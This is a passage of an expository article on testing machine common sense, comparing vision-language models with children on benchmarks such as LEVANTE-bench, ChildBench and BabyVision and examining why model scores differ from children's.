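The variants in Humanity's First Exam can be used to check, in part, whether models fail because they lack knowledge. A model that lacked a fact should fail all four prompts in a family that depends on it. But when one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family, it usually had trouble with only one prompt (in 61 to 85 per cent of such families) and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. This is good evidence that missing knowledge is not generally the cause, but weaker evidence about common sense, because Claude Fable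 5.2 judged that 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image.

In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. Some of these answers gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle although the prompt had changed its crucial condition, and others accepted a false premise. The rental car question seems to cause the same kind of error. The labels are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, which assigned them, was also one of the models tested, though a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause 84 per cent of the time.

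The smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors in carrying out a simple procedure. In 42 of the 132, the response worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Refusals also count as failures, whether or not the model could have answered the question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6 per cent of tries, and this alone lowered its score over 16 tries from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent.

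The cause of an error affects what a user can do about it. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 97 per cent. If the model misreads a question every time, the majority answer will also be wrong, and the user would do better to reword the question, for instance by asking how to get the car back to the agency.

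## Picture tasks taken by children and models

A written question about a pin and a carrot names both objects, so a program doesn't have to find the carrot on a kitchen table or notice the hole. Written questions also can't test whether a system can follow a moving object or do something with one. Vision remains a weak point even for strong models, as their mistakes on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam showed.

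### Two exams for machine common sense

In 2018 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published ideas for a programme that would give seeing and acting as much weight as reading. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) divided common sense into understanding how the physical world works, understanding why people behave as they do, and knowing the facts an average adult knows. Gunning thought machines lacked concepts tied to perception and movement. For example, a person asked whether an elephant can fit through a doorway probably pictures the elephant and the door.

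Gunning proposed two systems. The first would learn from experience, as a child does, and researchers would test it on experiments that psychologists have run on infants up to 18 months old. The second would learn by reading the web, and researchers would test it on the Allen Institute for AI's commonsense benchmarks, which include questions about physical and social situations.

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists show them an event that breaks a rule, such as an object that starts moving although nothing has touched it, and watch for surprise, which suggests the baby expected something else. Researchers call this method violation of expectation. In Gunning's exam, a program would watch videos of similar events and output a number for how unexpected each one was, which researchers could compare with the babies' reactions. Harder levels would require the program to learn about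 a new object or solve a problem in a simulated room. The experiments Gunning lists cover people as well as objects. In one, six-month-olds expected others to reach a goal with as little effort as possible.

The infant exam stops at 18 months, and the written exam is about adults. Readers of *Highlights* are between those ages, as are the children in more recent picture tests.

### LEVANTE-bench

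The largest of these comparisons uses data from LEVANTE, a project that gives children in several countries the same tasks and shares the results. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave six of the tasks to vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text.

| Task | What the child does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Picks the picture that matches a word | 4 |
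| Sentence understanding | Picks the picture that matches a sentence | 4 |
| Maths | Identifies and compares numbers, does sums and fractions | 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Finds the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern | 4 |
| Mental rotation | Tells a turned shape from its mirror image | 2 |
| Theory of mind | Says what someone in a story believes or feels | 2 to 4 |

The human answers came from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12: 1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. They gave 309,108 answers, about 200 each.

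The children did not all see the same items. To avoid boring or frustrating them, the software chose items to suit each child, so a raw percentage would be misleading. A child who gets 60 per cent of the hard items right may know more than one who gets 80 per cent of the easy ones. The project therefore estimates an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each item from the formula

P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

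If a child's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance of a right answer. The project also allows for guessing, which raises the chance to about 80 per cent when there are four options. With these estimates, Tan and colleagues could work out how the whole group would have done on every item.

The researchers tested 22 models: 19 open models with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

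Larger models generally did better. Models did fairly well on vocabulary, sentences and maths, where GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every item in the item-by-item comparison right. They did badly on matrix reasoning, and every model scored close to chance on mental rotation. In a preliminary study, three models specially trained for spatial reasoning each got 59 per cent on rotation, but a model can get the same score by favouring one answer position. After the researchers corrected for this bias, no wording of the instructions produced scores reliably above chance.

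Alibaba's smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored between 48 and 84 per cent on vocabulary depending on how the researchers phrased the task. Changing a few sentences in the instructions could probably make its score match those of children of quite different ages.

The low scores on matrices and rotation may also understate what the stronger models can do. Tan and colleagues limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens per answer and the open ones to 1,024, and some small models used all their tokens on reasoning before answering. Neural networks built specially for vision can do rotation well.

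### Do models make children's mistakes?

Tan and colleagues compared the models with the children on whole tasks, single items and wrong answers. Tasks that were hard for the children tended to be hard for the larger models too, but even the commercial models' results matched the children's less closely than the results of two halves of the children matched each other. This gap was mostly due to the models' very high scores on vocabulary and very low scores on rotation.

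Within a task, children and models agreed only weakly on which items were hard. Children found multiplication and fractions much harder than the other maths items, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, but the models did better with solid shapes.

To compare wrong answers, the researchers took the share of children who chose each option, *d*, and the share of a model's runs that chose it, *m*, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

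D(*d* ‖ *m*) = Σ *d* · ln(*d* / *m*)

The sum covers all the answer options, and zero means a perfect match. The comparison was made separately for children of different ability. In maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models were closest to the least able children, who were often the youngest, and the larger models were closest to the most able.

The measure can't establish that small models think like small children. Suppose 60 per cent of a group of children pick the right picture, 20 per cent pick a similar one, and 10 per cent pick each of the other two. A model that guesses evenly among the four scores 0.30. A model that is always right scores about 10, which is far worse, because it never picks options that some of the children picked. Most of that 10 comes from the tiny number (10⁻¹²) that the researchers add to every share to avoid dividing by zero. Ten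 runs are also few, since a model that picks an option one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of never picking it.

A small model and a struggling five-year-old may score alike because both are guessing, and a large model and a bright twelve-year-old may score alike because both are usually right. The differences between results on fractions and on counting are better evidence, and they suggest that children and models find different things difficult.

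### ChildBench

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, took a test for younger children and got a much more dramatic result. Their ChildBench has 5,346 questions about 4,890 pictures, in the style of kindergarten worksheets. It covers five domains:

- spatial reasoning, such as what shape a folded and cut sheet of paper will have when unfolded
- visual reasoning, such as matching figures that change in the same way
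- visual discrimination, such as finding the odd one out
- counting, such as how many objects are under a table
- visual tracking, such as which fruits a tangle of lines connects to a basket

In the published headline result, the best small model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, scored 52 per cent and five-year-olds scored 96 per cent, a gap of 44 points. The model reached 52 per cent only after the researchers trained it further on 3,743 of ChildBench's own questions. Larger models did better with the same training, so the smallest gap they found was about 32 points.

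| Model | Score as released (%) | Score after training on ChildBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 32.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 34.4 | 55.0 |
| InternVL3.0, 38 billion | 40.6 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | not trained |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | not trained |

The scores after training may overstate the models' ability. The researchers made 4,640 of the pictures from 86 templates, for example by swapping animals for fruit, so the training and test questions probably share many layouts.

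Some of the low scores come from the format. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 10 per cent on spatial reasoning, where many questions come with several separate pictures. On questions with more than one picture, it scored 19 per cent, but it scored 54 per cent when the researchers combined the same pictures into one image. Liu and colleagues take the original result as a sign that Gemini struggles with several images at once. That seems right, but it is a different weakness from being unable to imagine a folded sheet of paper.

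All the models in the table are now outdated. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the Gemini model was a preview version from May 2025, and the developers of the open models have released newer generations. The table shows what models could do around mid-2025.

### How fast the scores change

A similar, more recent test, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), has 388 picture puzzles that need as little language as possible. In one, lines run from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver has to say which bin each object goes into. Gemini 3 Pro described the lines in words as it traced them, and switched to the wrong one where they crossed. It still had the highest overall score of the models tested as of January 2026, 49.7 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 34.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 14.2. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1. Models found it especially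 hard to count the blocks in a drawing of a stack when some were hidden. The adults always got this right, and no model scored above 20.5 per cent.

Chen and colleagues think models fail because they turn the picture into words and lose detail. That may be true of the models they tested, but scores rose quickly. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that its 27-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 per cent on BabyVision in the April 2026 version and 65.7 per cent in the August version. The August version scored 85.6 per cent with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs while it answers.

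The model's vision probably didn't improve this much overall in four months. On two other picture tests in the same list, one of real-world perception and one of embodied intelligence, it gained only 1.8 and 3.0 points. Training on puzzles like BabyVision's would explain the difference, though Qwen doesn't give a reason, and the perception test had less room for improvement. The score with code is also hard to compare with a child's, because a program that enlarges part of a picture or traces a line does some of what the puzzles were meant to leave to the eye, although a child might well follow the line with a finger.

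### What real children add

Editors and researchers who write questions "for children" are guessing what children can do, and *BabyVision* shows that they can guess wrong. Its summary states that even three-year-olds solve its tasks effortlessly, but the paper's own results contradict this. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro beat the average three-year-old but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, so the three-year-olds must have been even further behind the six-year-olds. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

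ChildBench's score of 96 per cent for children comes from two five-year-olds, who answered 100 questions with their parents present. The marking was strict, because both children had to answer a question correctly for it to count, but the parents may have helped, if only by reading out and explaining the questions. The four questions marked wrong were all in spatial or visual reasoning. The result shows that some five-year-olds can do these puzzles, but two children are too few to show what a typical five-year-old scores or how much children differ.

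The LEVANTE sample shows how a child compares with many others, as the norming of an intelligence test does, and it also gives a difficulty for each item. Those difficulties made it possible to see that different sums are hard for models and for children. BrainPlay and SQUABU have no comparable data.

Testing children also limits what researchers can ask. Chen and colleagues had one 45-minute lesson with each group, so the children, all from one school, saw 20 puzzles rather than 388. Tan and colleagues tested children in schools in Colombia, in a laboratory in Canada and at home in Germany, so their data can't show whether children in one country are ahead of those in another.

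### What a picture leaves out

None of the three tests requires children or models to handle objects. Liu and colleagues took few pictures from early-education websites, partly because the worksheets there tell children to circle or colour things, and such tasks are awkward to turn into questions for a model. Chen and colleagues came closer to a hands-on task by having image generators draw their answers for 280 of the puzzles. The best generator scored 18.3 per cent, and none of the three generators solved any mazes. Chen and colleagues didn't give this version to people, so it has no human baseline.

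Social knowledge is almost absent too. Chen and colleagues removed pictures that required cultural knowledge, and none of ChildBench's five domains concerns people's motives. LEVANTE's theory-of-mind stories do concern motives and, unlike the bAbI stories, include a character who believes something false. But understanding that a girl will look for her ball where she left it is only a small part of knowing how people behave, and it doesn't help a child explain why people shake hands.

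Children doing a LEVANTE task choose an answer without having to explain it. Most of the models had to write a reason next to their answer, but Tan and colleagues compared only the choices, since the children had given no reasons. A child who picks the right picture by elimination gets the same mark as one who could say why it is right. The answer to the question about keys and locks, by contrast, is itself a reason.

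The items don't test personal memory, because each needs one option that is correct for everyone. In the puzzle with the bins, a child may remember that apple cores go on the compost heap at home, or that the blue bin is for paper. Neither memory helps, because the right bin is the one at the end of the line.
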